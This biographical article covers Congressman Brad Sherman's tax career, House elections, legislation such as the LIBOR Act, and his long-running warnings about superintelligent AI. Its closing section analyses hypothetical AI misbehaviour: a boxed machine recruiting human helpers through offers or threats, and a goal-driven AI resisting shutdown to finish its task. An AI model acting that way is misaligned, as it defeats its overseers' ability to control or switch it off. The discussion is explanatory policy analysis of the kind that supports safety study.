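# Brad Sherman's career in tax, Congress and artificial intelligence policy

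## Accountant, tax lawyer and elected tax official, 1974 to 1996

Brad Sherman, born in Los Angeles in 1954, is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from the Los Angeles area. He is also a tax lawyer and a certified public accountant (CPA), an accountant licensed by a state to sign audits of companies' accounts. Before he entered the House in January 1997, he spent six years on California's elected tax commission, mostly as chairman.

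People concerned with AI know Sherman for his warnings about superintelligence, an artificial mind that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Since the early 2000s he has warned that engineers may create such a mind and that it could displace humanity. In 2026 he proposed a federal research programme to prevent this. How much a House member can do about such a concern depends partly on rank. Sherman has been both a subcommittee chair, the majority-party member who runs a subcommittee and decides which hearings it holds, and a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a committee or subcommittee.

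### Training and private practice

Sherman graduated from UCLA in 1974 and from Harvard Law School in 1979, according to the official congressional biography in *Sherman, Brad (1954-)*, a page in Voteview's database of votes in Congress. The fullest independent account of these years is *Sherman Is Counting on His Penchant to Details*, a Los Angeles Times profile from his 1996 House campaign. According to the profile, he worked as an accountant for a year and a half between the two degrees and practised tax law for a decade after Harvard. At 14, he ran a mail-order stamp business, got a resale number from the Board of Equalization, which he would later chair, and paid sales tax to it.

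The details of Sherman's private career come from *Resume*, a document from his own congressional office. It describes him as a staff member of a "big-four CPA firm" who helped audit large businesses and government entities, and as an adviser on the tax law of major transactions. It also says he taught in Harvard Law School's International Tax Program and helped represent the Philippine government, under President Corazon Aquino, in a successful effort to seize the assets of the deposed president Ferdinand Marcos. Aquino took office only in 1986, so the Marcos work must date from Sherman's years as a lawyer, not his short time in accounting.

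Sherman's own biographies are the only sources for the Marcos case, the Harvard teaching and the audits at a large firm. That is no reason to disbelieve them, though "helped represent" doesn't show how large his part in the Marcos case was. His professional standing is better supported. *Sherman's Way*, a 1990 Los Angeles Times editorial, endorsed him "in a close call" and described him as a tax lawyer, a CPA and a tax-law specialist. From 1985 to 1989 he also sat on the board of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for government reform, and spoke for it against tax breaks for the oil and mining industries.

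### What the Board of Equalization did

California created the Board of Equalization in the 1870s to check abuses by county property assessors. The board became powerful only after 1933, when the state introduced a sales tax and had the board collect it. By 1993 the agency had 3,000 employees and a budget of $232 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxation Duplication*.

Its members combined jobs that most governments keep separate. They oversaw the collection of 25 taxes, including those on sales, alcohol, cigarettes and gasoline, and wrote the regulations interpreting the tax laws. They also sat as a tribunal to hear taxpayers' appeals, including those against the Franchise Tax Board, the separate agency that ran the state income tax. The Los Angeles Times' *Decision '94 / Special Guide to California's Elections* (1994) called the Board of Equalization the nation's only elected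 tax commission.

Voters in four districts of roughly seven million people each elected one member to a four-year term, and the state controller, elected statewide, held the fifth seat. Few voters followed these races. The Los Angeles Times' *Incumbents' Legal Woes a Boon to GOP* reported in 1990 that slate mailings, endorsements and the job title printed beside a candidate's name usually decided them. That autumn one member stayed on the ballot despite a federal felony conviction.

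The board's members chose their own chair, and they picked Sherman in March 1991, two months after he took office, according to the introduction to a Planning Report interview with him. At 36, he was the youngest chairman in the board's history. The chair had one vote in five and could not decide an appeal or pass a regulation alone, but the post came with a seat on the three-member Franchise Tax Board, alongside the controller and the governor's finance director. That gave Sherman one vote in three on income tax rules, in addition to his one in five on nearly everything else. The chair still holds that seat, as the California State Board of Equalization's *Sally J. Lieber Elected as BOE Chair for 2024* (2023) confirms.

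### The elections of 1990 and 1994

Sherman first ran for elective office in 1990, when the sitting member for District 2, which stretched from Santa Monica to San Francisco, was stepping down. He sold three condominiums and lent his campaign $400,000. *1990 California State Board of Equalization elections* lists him with 50.9% of the vote in a six-way Democratic primary. He then faced Claude Parrish, a Republican businessman.

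Sherman and Parrish traded accusations in the last days of the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sherman-Parrish Race Goes From Potholders to Brickbats* (1990). A Parrish mailer said that Arlo Smith, the Democratic candidate for attorney general, had refused to endorse Sherman. Sherman called it an outrageous "hit piece" and responded at a press conference with his arm around Smith's shoulders. A Sherman leaflet alleged that the state had shut down Parrish's ice cream company in 1985 for failure to pay income taxes. Parrish replied that he had sold the company in January 1983, ten days before the Franchise Tax Board suspended its licence for a month, and he promised to sue for libel. Sherman said that he had relied on public records, and that a suspension in 1983 could only have followed earlier delinquency. That may be right, but it does not support the leaflet's claim that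 the state shut the company down in 1985.

Sherman beat Claude W. Parrish by 51.1% to 38.8%. JoinCalifornia, an online election archive, lists 898,820 votes for Sherman (*Brad Sherman*) and 682,240 for Parrish (*Claude W. Parrish*).

New boundaries moved him to District 4, which covered most of Los Angeles County. In 1994 he beat Ernie Dynda, the Republican president of a taxpayers' organisation, by 53.8% to 36.3%. This time the dispute was about policy, specifically how California taxed multinational companies, which could choose between two ways of working out their taxable profit. The worldwide method taxed a share of the whole corporate group's profits. Separate accounting, which the federal government and most states used, started from the books of the individual business. Sherman wanted to make separate accounting compulsory. Dynda objected that a change might give some companies a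 loophole.

### What Sherman did with the office

Sherman's most technical achievement was a change to the formula for taxing companies that operate in several states. A state can tax only part of such a company's profit. California had set that part by averaging three fractions: the shares of the company's property, payroll and sales that lay in the state. Sherman wanted to count sales twice:

old share = (property + payroll + sales) ÷ 3

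new share = (property + payroll + 2 × sales) ÷ 4

The new formula rewards companies for producing in California and taxes them more if they only sell there. For a manufacturer with all its plants and staff in California and a tenth of its sales there, the share of profit subject to California tax falls from 70% to 55%. For a competitor with the same share of sales in California but no plants or staff there, it rises from about 3.3% to 5%.

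A board regulation could not do this, so Sherman needed a statute. State senator Kopp introduced the bill, which became law in 1993. The Los Angeles Times reported Sherman's own assessment that the law helped to preserve manufacturing jobs.

He ran into the same limit over the sales tax. Cities received tax revenue from sales made within their borders, so they courted car dealers and discount stores and neglected factories. The board amended its rules so that a city with an out-of-state company's warehouse would get the revenue from goods sold from it. Sherman told The Planning Report that "the amount we can accomplish through regulation is modest", and he proposed a law that would divide the money among cities according to how many people lived and worked in each.

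Sherman's second seat, on the Franchise Tax Board, may have mattered more in a dispute over renters' tax refunds. Governor Pete Wilson, a Republican, wanted to delay about $400 million in refunds to low-income renters to help balance the budget. Sherman and Gray Davis, then the state controller, blocked him, probably by using their two votes on the three-member board. Both were Democrats. The 1996 profile also credits Sherman with persuading President Clinton to side with California in a Supreme Court case that let the state keep nearly $2 billion in taxes from foreign-owned businesses, though it is hard to judge from outside how much his persuasion counted.

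Opinions of him at the time were mixed. Fred Main, general counsel of the California Chamber of Commerce, said that Sherman had "an iron-trap mind, but he is into minutiae", and that Sherman did not go far out of his way for business. Some liberals had hoped to see more of the Common Cause campaigner in him. Staff and business representatives described long sessions over a sentence or a comma in a draft regulation. Sherman replied that he could live with a reputation for doing the job too carefully.

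### The snack tax

Sherman became known outside tax circles through a tax that he opposed but his agency had to collect. In 1991 Wilson and the Legislature faced a projected deficit of $14.3 billion, so they raised the sales tax by 1.25 cents on the dollar and extended it to candy, snack foods, bottled water, newspapers and magazines. The changes took effect in mid-July.

Legislators kept the sales tax exemption for food but listed products that would no longer count as food. The Los Angeles Times column *When a Snack Isn't*, written while the bill was pending, quoted the list, which included cookies; crackers other than soda, graham and arrowroot crackers; potato chips; pretzels; popcorn; and "snack cakes or pies". Shops therefore had to charge tax on a cupcake, which is a snack cake, but not on a muffin, regardless of how much sugar or fat either contained.

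The board's staff turned the list into a ten-page guide for shops, which added more odd distinctions. Brownies and Ritz crackers were snacks, but doughnuts and saltines, which are soda crackers, were food. The Los Angeles Times' *Sales Tax Hike Rings Up Confusion on First Day* (1991) printed a selection from the board's rules in which a slice of pie from a deli was exempt but a prepackaged snack pie was taxable. Time's *Tax Whacks Snack Packs* reported that chocolate chips were exempt as a baking product, while chocolate kisses were taxable as candy. A shopkeeper therefore had to know what a product was, how the maker had packaged it and sometimes how the customer was meant to use it.

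New products needed their own rulings. In September 1991 officials decided that a pressed sheet of dried fruit was food and not a snack, and the decision remains in the law guide of the state's present sales tax department as CDTFA's *Annotation 245.1075* (1991). The board's lawyers were still checking lists seven months into the tax, when Jugum, an assistant chief counsel, approved a new "Sample Listing of Snack Foods and Candy" in *Document Review for Accuracy and Consistency with Current Statutory Law* (1992).

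Supermarkets coped because they could load the classifications into their scanners. Small shops had no scanners and reported their own taxable sales, which made the tax hard to enforce. The Los Angeles Times' *New State Taxes Levy Confusion as Debut Nears* (1991) found that the board posted 850,000 notices in the week before the start, and that many owners still had not heard of the change two days later. The federal food stamp programme still treated Ding Dongs, a packaged chocolate cake, as food, and California could not tax food stamp purchases, so the cake cost less with stamps than with cash. When the tax ended, a grocer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Snack Tax Ends--Along With Much Frustration* (1992) that classifying crackers had come down to guesswork, while a doughnut shop owner had never heard of the tax and had never charged it.

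Voters repealed the snack tax in November 1992 through Proposition 163, with 66.62% in favour. Nobody filed a ballot argument against the measure, according to the summary in *Ends Taxation of Certain Food Products* (1992). The state's Legislative Analyst put the cost to the state at $210 million in the first year and $330 million a year after that, with further losses for local governments. The proposition also wrote the exemption into the state constitution, so the Legislature could not restore the tax on its own. An assemblywoman who wanted to bring it back had to seek a constitutional amendment, the Associated Press reported in *California lawmaker wants to bring back sales tax on snacks* (2016).

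Sherman's staff have long described him as the leader of the repeal. *About Brad Sherman*, from the Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, says he "led the successful fight to repeal the snack tax", a phrase the office was still using in 2020. Independent sources support part of this. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1996 that he had led the fight against the tax and had campaigned for the initiative. Newspapers across the country printed his joke that his district "should have elected Julia Child" instead of a tax lawyer.

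Other people were responsible for the initiative itself. Its official proponent was Richard Floyd, a member of the state Assembly, who signed the ballot argument with Assemblywoman Jackie Speier and the director of the California Bottled Water Association. The grocers also backed repeal. Sherman was the tax's best-known critic. He was well placed to criticize it because his own agency had published the distinction between cupcakes and muffins that he made fun of. It is fair to call him the leader of the public argument, but the evidence does not show that he led the repeal campaign.

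### The last years on the board

California taxed the transfer of illustrations but not of literary manuscripts, and in January 1996 the board had to decide which category comic strips fell into. Sherman voted with a 3–2 majority to exempt cartoons and comics. Some cartoonists complained that the new rules would still tax certain illustrations, and that summer nearly three dozen of them put caricatures of Sherman on a website, according to *Drawing Fire* in the Los Angeles Times. A San Francisco lawyer who knew the field thought the criticism of Sherman was unfair because the board had taxed illustrations since 1939.

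Sherman served on the California State Board of Equalization from January 1991 to January 1997, when he left for the House seat he had won the previous November. The congressional biography and his 2009 website give his time on the board as 1990 to 1995, and his 2020 website gives it as 1991 to 1996. The board's *List of Members* (2023) lists him in the District 2 seat for the term that began in 1991 and in the District 4 seat from 1995, with John Chiang becoming acting member in January 1997. Sherman was elected in 1990, and his biographies give 1995 as the end of his chairmanship. He may not have chaired the board continuously, since he said in the Planning Report interview that he had held the post "much of the time".

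## Elections, committee posts and legislation in the US House

### The elections of 1996, 2012 and 2026

Sherman was elected to the House in 1996 from California's 24th district, after the Democratic incumbent, Anthony Beilenson, decided not to run again. He won 53.7% of the vote in a seven-candidate Democratic primary. In the general election he beat Rich Sybert, the Republican who had lost to Beilenson by only two points in the Republican landslide of 1994, by 49.4% to 43.6%, a margin of 12,564 votes. Sherman has won every general election since by a wider margin, taking 57.3% in 1998 and at least 60% every two years from 2000 to 2024.

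The hardest of those later races was against a fellow Democrat, Howard Berman, after new boundaries following the 2010 census put both men's homes in the 30th district. Berman had chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee while Sherman ran one of its subcommittees. He had far more support among senior politicians, including Governor Jerry Brown, both of California's senators, more than 20 House members, and the Republican senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham, all of whom endorsed him. Former president Bill Clinton and Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, endorsed Sherman.

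The new district boundaries also favored Sherman. The district kept about 60% of his old territory, while only about 20% of Berman's former voters lived in it. Under California's top-two system, all candidates run on one primary ballot and the leading two advance to the November election, whatever their party. Sherman led Berman by 42% to 32% in the June 2012 primary and won by 60.3% to 39.7% in November. The endorsements probably mattered less than the fact that Sherman had already represented many more of the voters.

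In the first counts after the June 2026 top-two primary, Sherman trailed Larry Thompson, a Republican lawyer and film producer, by about a thousand votes, according to JNS's *Sherman advances in California primary, defeats J Street-backed challenger*. Later ballots put Sherman ahead. The Santa Monica Daily Press listed him first with 76,755 votes (36.8%) and Thompson second with 68,295 (32.7%).

Thompson was the only Republican on the ballot, while seven Democrats split 66.6% of the vote. Sherman's strongest Democratic challenger was Jake Levine, a former national security official in the Biden administration, who finished with 15.2%. The political action committee of J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, backed Levine. Sherman told JNS that he was proud of his own pro-Israel record. His share of the Democratic vote fell from about 83% in the 2024 primary to 55% in 2026.

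New boundaries also hurt Sherman a little. In November 2025 California voters approved Proposition 50, a new congressional map that favoured Democrats overall but made his seat, now the 32nd, slightly less safe. The district includes part of Ventura County, where Thompson led Sherman by 51.7% to 25.5% a week after the primary. Sherman led by 39.3% to 28.9% in Los Angeles County, which cast about 85% of the votes, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 32* (2026), the source for both counties' results.

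Sherman was the only Democrat left in the race, so the general election was unlikely to be close. Cook Political Report's *California CA-32 House 2026* rated the seat "Solid D" and predicted a much easier contest than the primary. Sherman won re-election on November 3, but his final margin is not yet official because the state has until December 11 to certify the result. In *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, Miller (2026) counted 48 Democrats and four Republicans in the state's new delegation. Two other Democratic incumbents from California lost to challengers from their own party.

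### Committee posts

Committees do most of the House's detailed work on legislation, and the majority party holds every chair. Democrats controlled the House for only eight of Sherman's first 30 years there, from 2007 to 2010 and from 2019 to 2022, and he chaired a subcommittee in each of those years. The table draws mainly on two résumés from his congressional office, one from 2017 and one from 2022.

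| Committee or subcommittee | Years | Sherman's role |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Services | 1997 to present | Member |
| Investor Protection, Entrepreneurship and Capital Markets | 2020–2022 | Subcommittee chair |
| Capital Markets | 2023 to present | Ranking member |
| Foreign Affairs | 1997 to present | Member |
| Terrorism, Nonproliferation and Trade | 2007–2010 | Subcommittee chair |
| Terrorism, Nonproliferation and Trade | 2011–2014 | Ranking member |
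| Asia and the Pacific | 2015–2018 | Ranking member |
| Asia, the Pacific and Nonproliferation | 2019 | Subcommittee chair |
| Budget | 1997 | Member |
| Science | 1998–1999, 2003–2007, 2019–2022 | Member |
| Judiciary | 2007–2009 | Member |

The 2017 résumé dates Sherman's move from the terrorism subcommittee to the Asia subcommittee to 2013. That looks two years too early, because Eni Faleomavaega of American Samoa was the senior Democrat on the Asia subcommittee until he left Congress in January 2015.

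As a chair, Sherman held hearings on sanctions and arms control, and also on less expected subjects such as the genetic modification of humans. In 2020 he ran to lead the full Foreign Affairs Committee, but his colleagues chose Gregory Meeks of New York, who had served on it for less time.

In July 2017, Sherman introduced an article of impeachment against President Trump, arguing that Trump had tried to obstruct justice by firing FBI Director James Comey. Only one colleague, Al Green of Texas, co-sponsored it. The Judiciary Committee never acted on it, and Sherman, as a member of the minority, could not force it to.

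Sherman sits on the Financial Services and Foreign Affairs committees. He no longer sits on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, the standards agency that would run the research programme in his 2026 AI bill. House Democrats normally fill subcommittee posts around the start of a new Congress, the next of which begins in January 2027. Sherman is the ranking member of the capital markets subcommittee and would be an obvious candidate to chair it if Democrats held the majority.

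In December 2017, eight former aides described a toxic atmosphere in Sherman's Washington and California offices, with frequent verbal abuse from him and senior staff. Sherman acknowledged being "a demanding boss" but denied that his management had kept employees from reporting a colleague's alleged misconduct.

### Replacing LIBOR

The Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act is the law that most clearly shows Sherman's professional background. He introduced it in July 2021, while chairing the investor protection subcommittee. It dealt with the narrow question of what a borrower should pay when the interest rate named in the contract no longer exists.

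LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day a panel of banks submitted figures for loans of different lengths, and an administrator discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Mortgages, student loans, corporate bonds and derivatives around the world used the result. A typical business loan might charge three-month LIBOR plus 2%, with the rate resetting every quarter.

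LIBOR was weak because it relied on banks' estimates rather than records of actual loans. Investigators found that traders at several banks had pushed the submissions up or down to profit from their own positions. Lending between banks also shrank after the 2008 financial crisis, leaving the banks few real transactions on which to base their estimates. Regulators decided to end LIBOR, and its main dollar rates stopped at the end of June 2023.

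New contracts could use another rate, but many old ones had no instructions for a permanent end to LIBOR. Others required someone to telephone banks for quotes or to keep using the last published figure. Keeping the last figure would have turned a floating-rate bond into a fixed-rate one, with a large gain for either the issuer or the investors, depending on where rates went next. The parties could not always agree on an amendment, and a 1939 federal law required the consent of every affected bondholder to change the interest on many bonds.

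Sherman's subcommittee held a hearing on the problem in April 2021, three months before he introduced the bill. The act sorts old contracts by their fallback clause, the part that says what happens if the original rate is unavailable:

1. It strikes out any fallback that depends on LIBOR itself or on a poll of banks about their lending rates.
2. If the remaining clause names a workable substitute, such as the prime rate that banks publish, the contract keeps it.
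3. If the clause gives a particular person the power to choose a new rate, that person may choose the one selected by the Federal Reserve and gains protection from lawsuits by doing so. If the person makes no choice in time, the Federal Reserve's rate applies anyway.
4. If nothing usable remains, the Federal Reserve's rate replaces LIBOR automatically.

The parties can still agree in writing to do something else. The replacement is not a breach of contract, and neither side can use it as a reason to end the contract.

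The Federal Reserve's substitute is based on SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. SOFR comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, so it is harder to manipulate. It also tends to be lower than LIBOR, because LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail and because most LIBOR loans ran for longer than a night. A straight swap would therefore have given borrowers a discount at lenders' expense. To prevent that, the act adds a fixed adjustment for each length of loan. For the business loan above, the change is:

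old rate = three-month LIBOR + 2%

new rate = three-month Term SOFR + 0.26161% + 2%

Term SOFR is a version of the rate that looks ahead over a set period. If it is 4%, the borrower pays about 6.26%. On a $10 million loan, the adjustment adds $26,161 a year, which the lender would otherwise have lost. The adjustment is the median gap between LIBOR and SOFR over five years, so it is fair on average but not on every date. For consumer loans, the act phased it in over a year to avoid a sudden jump in payments.

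The House passed Sherman's bill by 415 to 9 in December 2021, and Congress enacted it in March 2022 as part of a large spending package. A committee of banks and other financial firms, convened by the Federal Reserve, had already worked out the basic design in a similar law for New York, which the state adopted in 2021. Sherman took this technical fix to Congress and got it through, so that one rule covered the whole country. The work was similar to what he had done on the Board of Equalization, where he had also spent his time on formulas whose details determined who paid.

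In 2004 Sherman introduced the US-Israel Energy Cooperation Act, which offered grants for joint research on renewable energy and energy efficiency, and Congress included a version in its 2007 energy law. In 1997, as a new member of the Budget Committee, he secured an amendment to the budget resolution that made room for an extra $700 million to buy environmentally important land. A budget resolution sets spending targets but does not itself release any money.

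### The 2008 bank rescue

In September 2008, President Bush's administration asked Congress for authority to spend up to $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The leaders of both parties supported the plan, but Sherman helped organize the opposition in the House, which rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. Four days later, the House passed a revised version, which Sherman also opposed.

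Sherman accused the administration of creating panic so that Congress would approve the bill without reading it properly, and he said on the House floor that a few members had been warned of martial law if they voted no. He also objected that a foreign bank could transfer its bad assets to an American affiliate, which could then sell them to the US Treasury, so taxpayers might rescue investors in London or Shanghai.

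Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, replied that delay was the greater danger, because sound businesses would be unable to pay their workers if banks stopped lending. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 778 points on the day of the first vote, which seemed to support their view.

The Congressional Budget Office eventually put the net cost of the rescue at roughly $31 billion, a small fraction of the headline sum, which counts against predictions of a giveaway on the scale critics feared. But within weeks the Treasury had largely dropped the plan to buy bad assets and bought shares in banks instead, so the loophole Sherman described was barely tested. His complaint about haste holds up better, since the administration changed the programme's central purpose so soon after Congress had approved it.

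### The call to ban cryptocurrency

Sherman has sought tighter restrictions on cryptocurrency than almost any other member of Congress. At a hearing in July 2018, he proposed that the United States prohibit its citizens from buying or mining it. In May 2019, he asked colleagues to join him on a bill to outlaw purchases.

Sherman's two main arguments against cryptocurrency are that it helps criminals and tax evaders hide money and that it threatens the dollar's international role. The second matters to him because of his foreign policy work. Most large international payments pass through the dollar system, so the US government can punish a foreign bank by cutting off its access. A successful rival to the dollar would weaken that power and make American sanctions less effective.

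Patrick McHenry, then the senior Republican on the Financial Services Committee, answered in 2019 that governments could not stop the technology and should not try. Other supporters of cryptocurrency point out that many transactions leave a permanent public record, which investigators can follow. They also note that the most widely used stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, are tied to the dollar. Their issuers hold large amounts of US government debt, so the coins may spread the dollar abroad instead of displacing it.

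That last reply is a strong objection to Sherman's currency argument but not to his worry about sanctions, because a token can be worth exactly one dollar and still move between two people without passing through an American bank. Sherman has lost the political argument so far. He conceded to the Los Angeles Times in 2022 that a ban was unlikely any time soon and blamed the industry's lobbying and campaign money. In 2025 Congress created a federal licensing system for stablecoins, which gave part of the industry the official standing he had wanted to deny it.

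### Sanctions on Iran

Sherman introduced or co-sponsored more than 20 bills on Iran between 2009 and 2012. One of his main targets was a gap in company law that could let US firms keep Iranian business by running it from Europe or the Gulf. American firms could not trade with Iran themselves, but a foreign subsidiary often could because it was legally a separate company. Sherman also wanted to cut American funding for international organisations that lent to Iran.

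In 2012, Congress largely closed the subsidiary gap with a law that made American parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' dealings with Iran. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Florida Republican, introduced it. Sherman had pressed for this change for years, though the law had many other supporters. Business groups had objected to the wider sanctions campaign, arguing that rules reaching beyond American borders would anger allies and shift contracts to foreign competitors.

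In 2015 Sherman was one of 25 House Democrats who voted against President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. He thought the agreement was beneficial in its early years, when Iran had to give up most of its enriched uranium, but dangerous in later years, when limits on enrichment would expire. Obama replied that the agreement blocked Iran's routes to a bomb and that other countries would not keep up their sanctions if Congress rejected it.

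Sherman returned to tax law when war with Iran pushed oil prices up in 2026. His Iran War Oil Crisis Windfall Profits Tax Act would impose a 100% tax on the part of the crude price above $75 a barrel during the war, so the tax at $95 would be $20 a barrel. The proposal would stop oil companies from profiting from the crisis, but producers would have no more reason to pump oil at $95 than at $75, at a time when buyers most needed extra supply.

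## How AI became a recurring concern, 2000 to 2019

Sherman traces his concern about AI to 2000. In *Issues of the Day*, a House floor speech, Sherman (2023) said he had first addressed "engineered intelligence" 23 years earlier. He uses the term for intelligence above the human level, whether computer or genetic engineers create it. The date is his own recollection, but it is plausible. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that such warnings from scientists and novelists had spurred Sherman's questions. Congressional documents record his interest in detail from spring 2003.

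### The nanotechnology hearing of April 2003

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In early 2003 the House Science Committee was working on H.R. 766, a bill to give federal nanotechnology research a permanent legal basis, and on April 9 it held a hearing on the field's effects on society. AI came up because Sherman, a committee member, counted genetic engineering as "wet" nanotechnology and computer engineering as "dry" nanotechnology, and thought either could produce a mind greater than a human's.

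The House Committee on Science's transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists four witnesses. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who had written two books on intelligent machines. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University. Langdon Winner was a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that educates the public about nanotechnology.

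Much of the discussion concerned the health effects of tiny particles and the feasibility of self-replicating machines. Sherman said he had hours of questions but only five minutes, and offered to buy the witnesses lunch. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given people nuclear fusion, and he compared the arrival of a higher intelligence to the Neanderthals' first sight of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He then asked each witness how many years it would take for nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's.

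Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." He objected to spending public money on "a successor species to the human being", and Sherman later used "successor species" in the title of a speech. Kurzweil disagreed, pointing out that some people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains. He expected technology to enhance humans rather than replace them.

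Colvin leaned towards Kurzweil's view but thought such possibilities too distant to study accurately. She preferred to spend the money studying the health effects of particles already in use. Her objection was reasonable, because research on a machine that nobody can yet describe may produce little of use. Sherman answered in the House debate on May 7, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). He accepted that the problem would not arrive that decade, but argued that society would need more than a decade to work out a response. He said a new intelligence might be humanity's protector or its competitor, or might keep people as pets.

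### Who wrote the AI clause

President Bush signed the resulting law, Public Law 108-153, in December 2003. Its text, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), includes AI that exceeds human capacity among the concerns that the federal nanotechnology programme must consider. The wording changed as the bill moved through Congress:

| Version | Wording on AI |
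|---|---|
| H.R. 766 as introduced, February 2003 | None, only "societal and ethical concerns" |
| H.R. 766 after committee amendments, May 2003 | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" |
| Final law, December 2003 | "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

Sherman was responsible for the change in May. The House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that he offered an amendment on environmental concerns and non-human intelligence, and that the committee adopted it by voice vote. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) also named him as the sponsor.

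It is less clear who wrote the final wording. The House passed its bill by 405 to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Congress instead enacted a Senate bill, in a version that Senators Ron Wyden and George Allen proposed in November. The agency described this version as "preconferenced", meaning that the two chambers had already settled their differences, so negotiators from either chamber may have written the sentence on AI. Sherman deserves credit for getting AI into the House bill, but not necessarily for the law's wording.

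Another of his amendments required a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines to be safe. Its topics included AI and "human brain extenders". The House bill had allowed six years for the study, but the final law required it sooner, as part of a review due in June 2005.

Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, proposed an amendment to reserve at least 5% of the bill's funds for research on social and ethical questions, a share they based on the Human Genome Project. The bill authorized about $2.36 billion over three years, so the amendment would have set aside roughly $118 million. The committee rejected it by voice vote. Sherman and Bell won a requirement that the programme's annual report show spending on this research, and a version of that requirement became law.

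The AI clause required research on the concerns, related work at the new nanotechnology centres, and public discussions such as citizens' panels, but it placed no limit on what anyone could build. It covered only AI that nanotechnology might help to create, so better learning software for ordinary computers was outside its scope, however capable the software became.

### The successor-species argument

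In a commencement address at UCLA in June 2005, Sherman told graduates that engineers were about three decades from building a self-aware computer far more intelligent than any human, "even surpassing the capacity of those of us with UCLA degrees." He quoted the line when he spoke there again 21 years later, according to *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, 2026).

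Sherman gave his fullest early statement on AI in a keynote speech to a healthcare technology conference on December 10, 2007. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007) is a version he updated in October 2013, so it is not a transcript of the speech. For example, it cites an article from spring 2008 and uses the past tense for his chairmanship of the nonproliferation subcommittee, which he held until 2010. Sherman had already drawn the text's central distinction, between intelligence and ambition, by 2003, when he told The Hill that nobody knew whether engineers could make a computer "self-aware and ambitious".

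The speech also overstates the evidence from the 2003 hearing. Sherman cites a "consensus of experts" that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Only Kurzweil and Peterson had given figures close to that. Sherman had also asked about every branch of nanotechnology, including genetic engineering, not just computers.

**Computers help to build better computers.** Sherman calls this a positive feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good had made a similar argument in 1965, and in its modest form it is plainly true, since engineers have used software to design chips for decades. Whether the loop leads to a sudden leap depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes two years and every later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is:

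2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of improvements would then arrive within four years, nearly all of them at the end. Progress would instead be steady if every round took two years, and it would slow down if the easy improvements came first. Sherman gives no reason to expect the fastest case. He also predicts that the new technology's arrival will be "gradual, not explosive", which is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop.

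**An isolated machine can find human helpers.** Some people think that an intelligent and malevolent computer would be harmless if it had no way to act on the world. Sherman replies that somebody would sell it hands "in return for a good stock tip". This is one of his better arguments, because a machine is useful only if people receive its answers, and those answers can carry an offer or a threat. Its owners could limit who talks to it and check what it tells them, but a single corrupt or careless insider might be enough to defeat these precautions. Companies have since connected many AI systems to the internet, so the systems often aren't isolated to begin with.

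The premise does assume that the machine has some reason to make the offer. For that, Sherman needs to explain where ambition comes from.

Sherman argued that a computer could be intelligent without having ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world so as to survive, and usually to spread. He said his washing machine does not seem to care whether he turns it off, but his pet mouse does. A highly intelligent computer might resemble the washing machine. Sherman took some comfort from this and urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to design computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no ambition.

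Sherman is right that intelligence and a survival instinct are separate. A chess program can beat every human player without any drive to keep running. But a machine with no survival instinct may still try to stay on because it has a job to finish. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an influential version of this objection in 2008, a few months after the speech. Suppose a machine with a long task estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 10% chance if someone switches it off. If it picks whichever plan is most likely to finish the task, it will favour plans that keep it from being switched off. Almost any other long task would give it the same reason to do so.

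The washing machine is therefore a poor test, because it doesn't plan. The objection applies only to a machine that pursues a goal over time, understands that people can switch it off and has some means of preventing them. A program that answers one question and stops would gain little from staying on. Engineers might also build a machine that treats a human's wish to switch it off as a reason to stop, though nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a very capable system. Researchers now test AI models for signs of self-preservation.

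This weakens Sherman's grounds for comfort more than his warning. If ordinary goals can produce the behaviour he fears, avoiding self-awareness is not enough to prevent it, and a designer might build an ambitious machine without intending to.

Sherman argues that DNA is ambitious because it evolved, and that microbes that did not seek to survive or replicate "didn't". Genetic engineers therefore start with material that already has a trait computer engineers might never add. His explanation is sound for why animals avoid danger, but less exact about what evolution favours, which is the spread of genes and not always the survival of the animal. A honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a person to defend the hive. Inherited drives can also change, as breeders have shown by making dogs and cattle far tamer than their wild ancestors.

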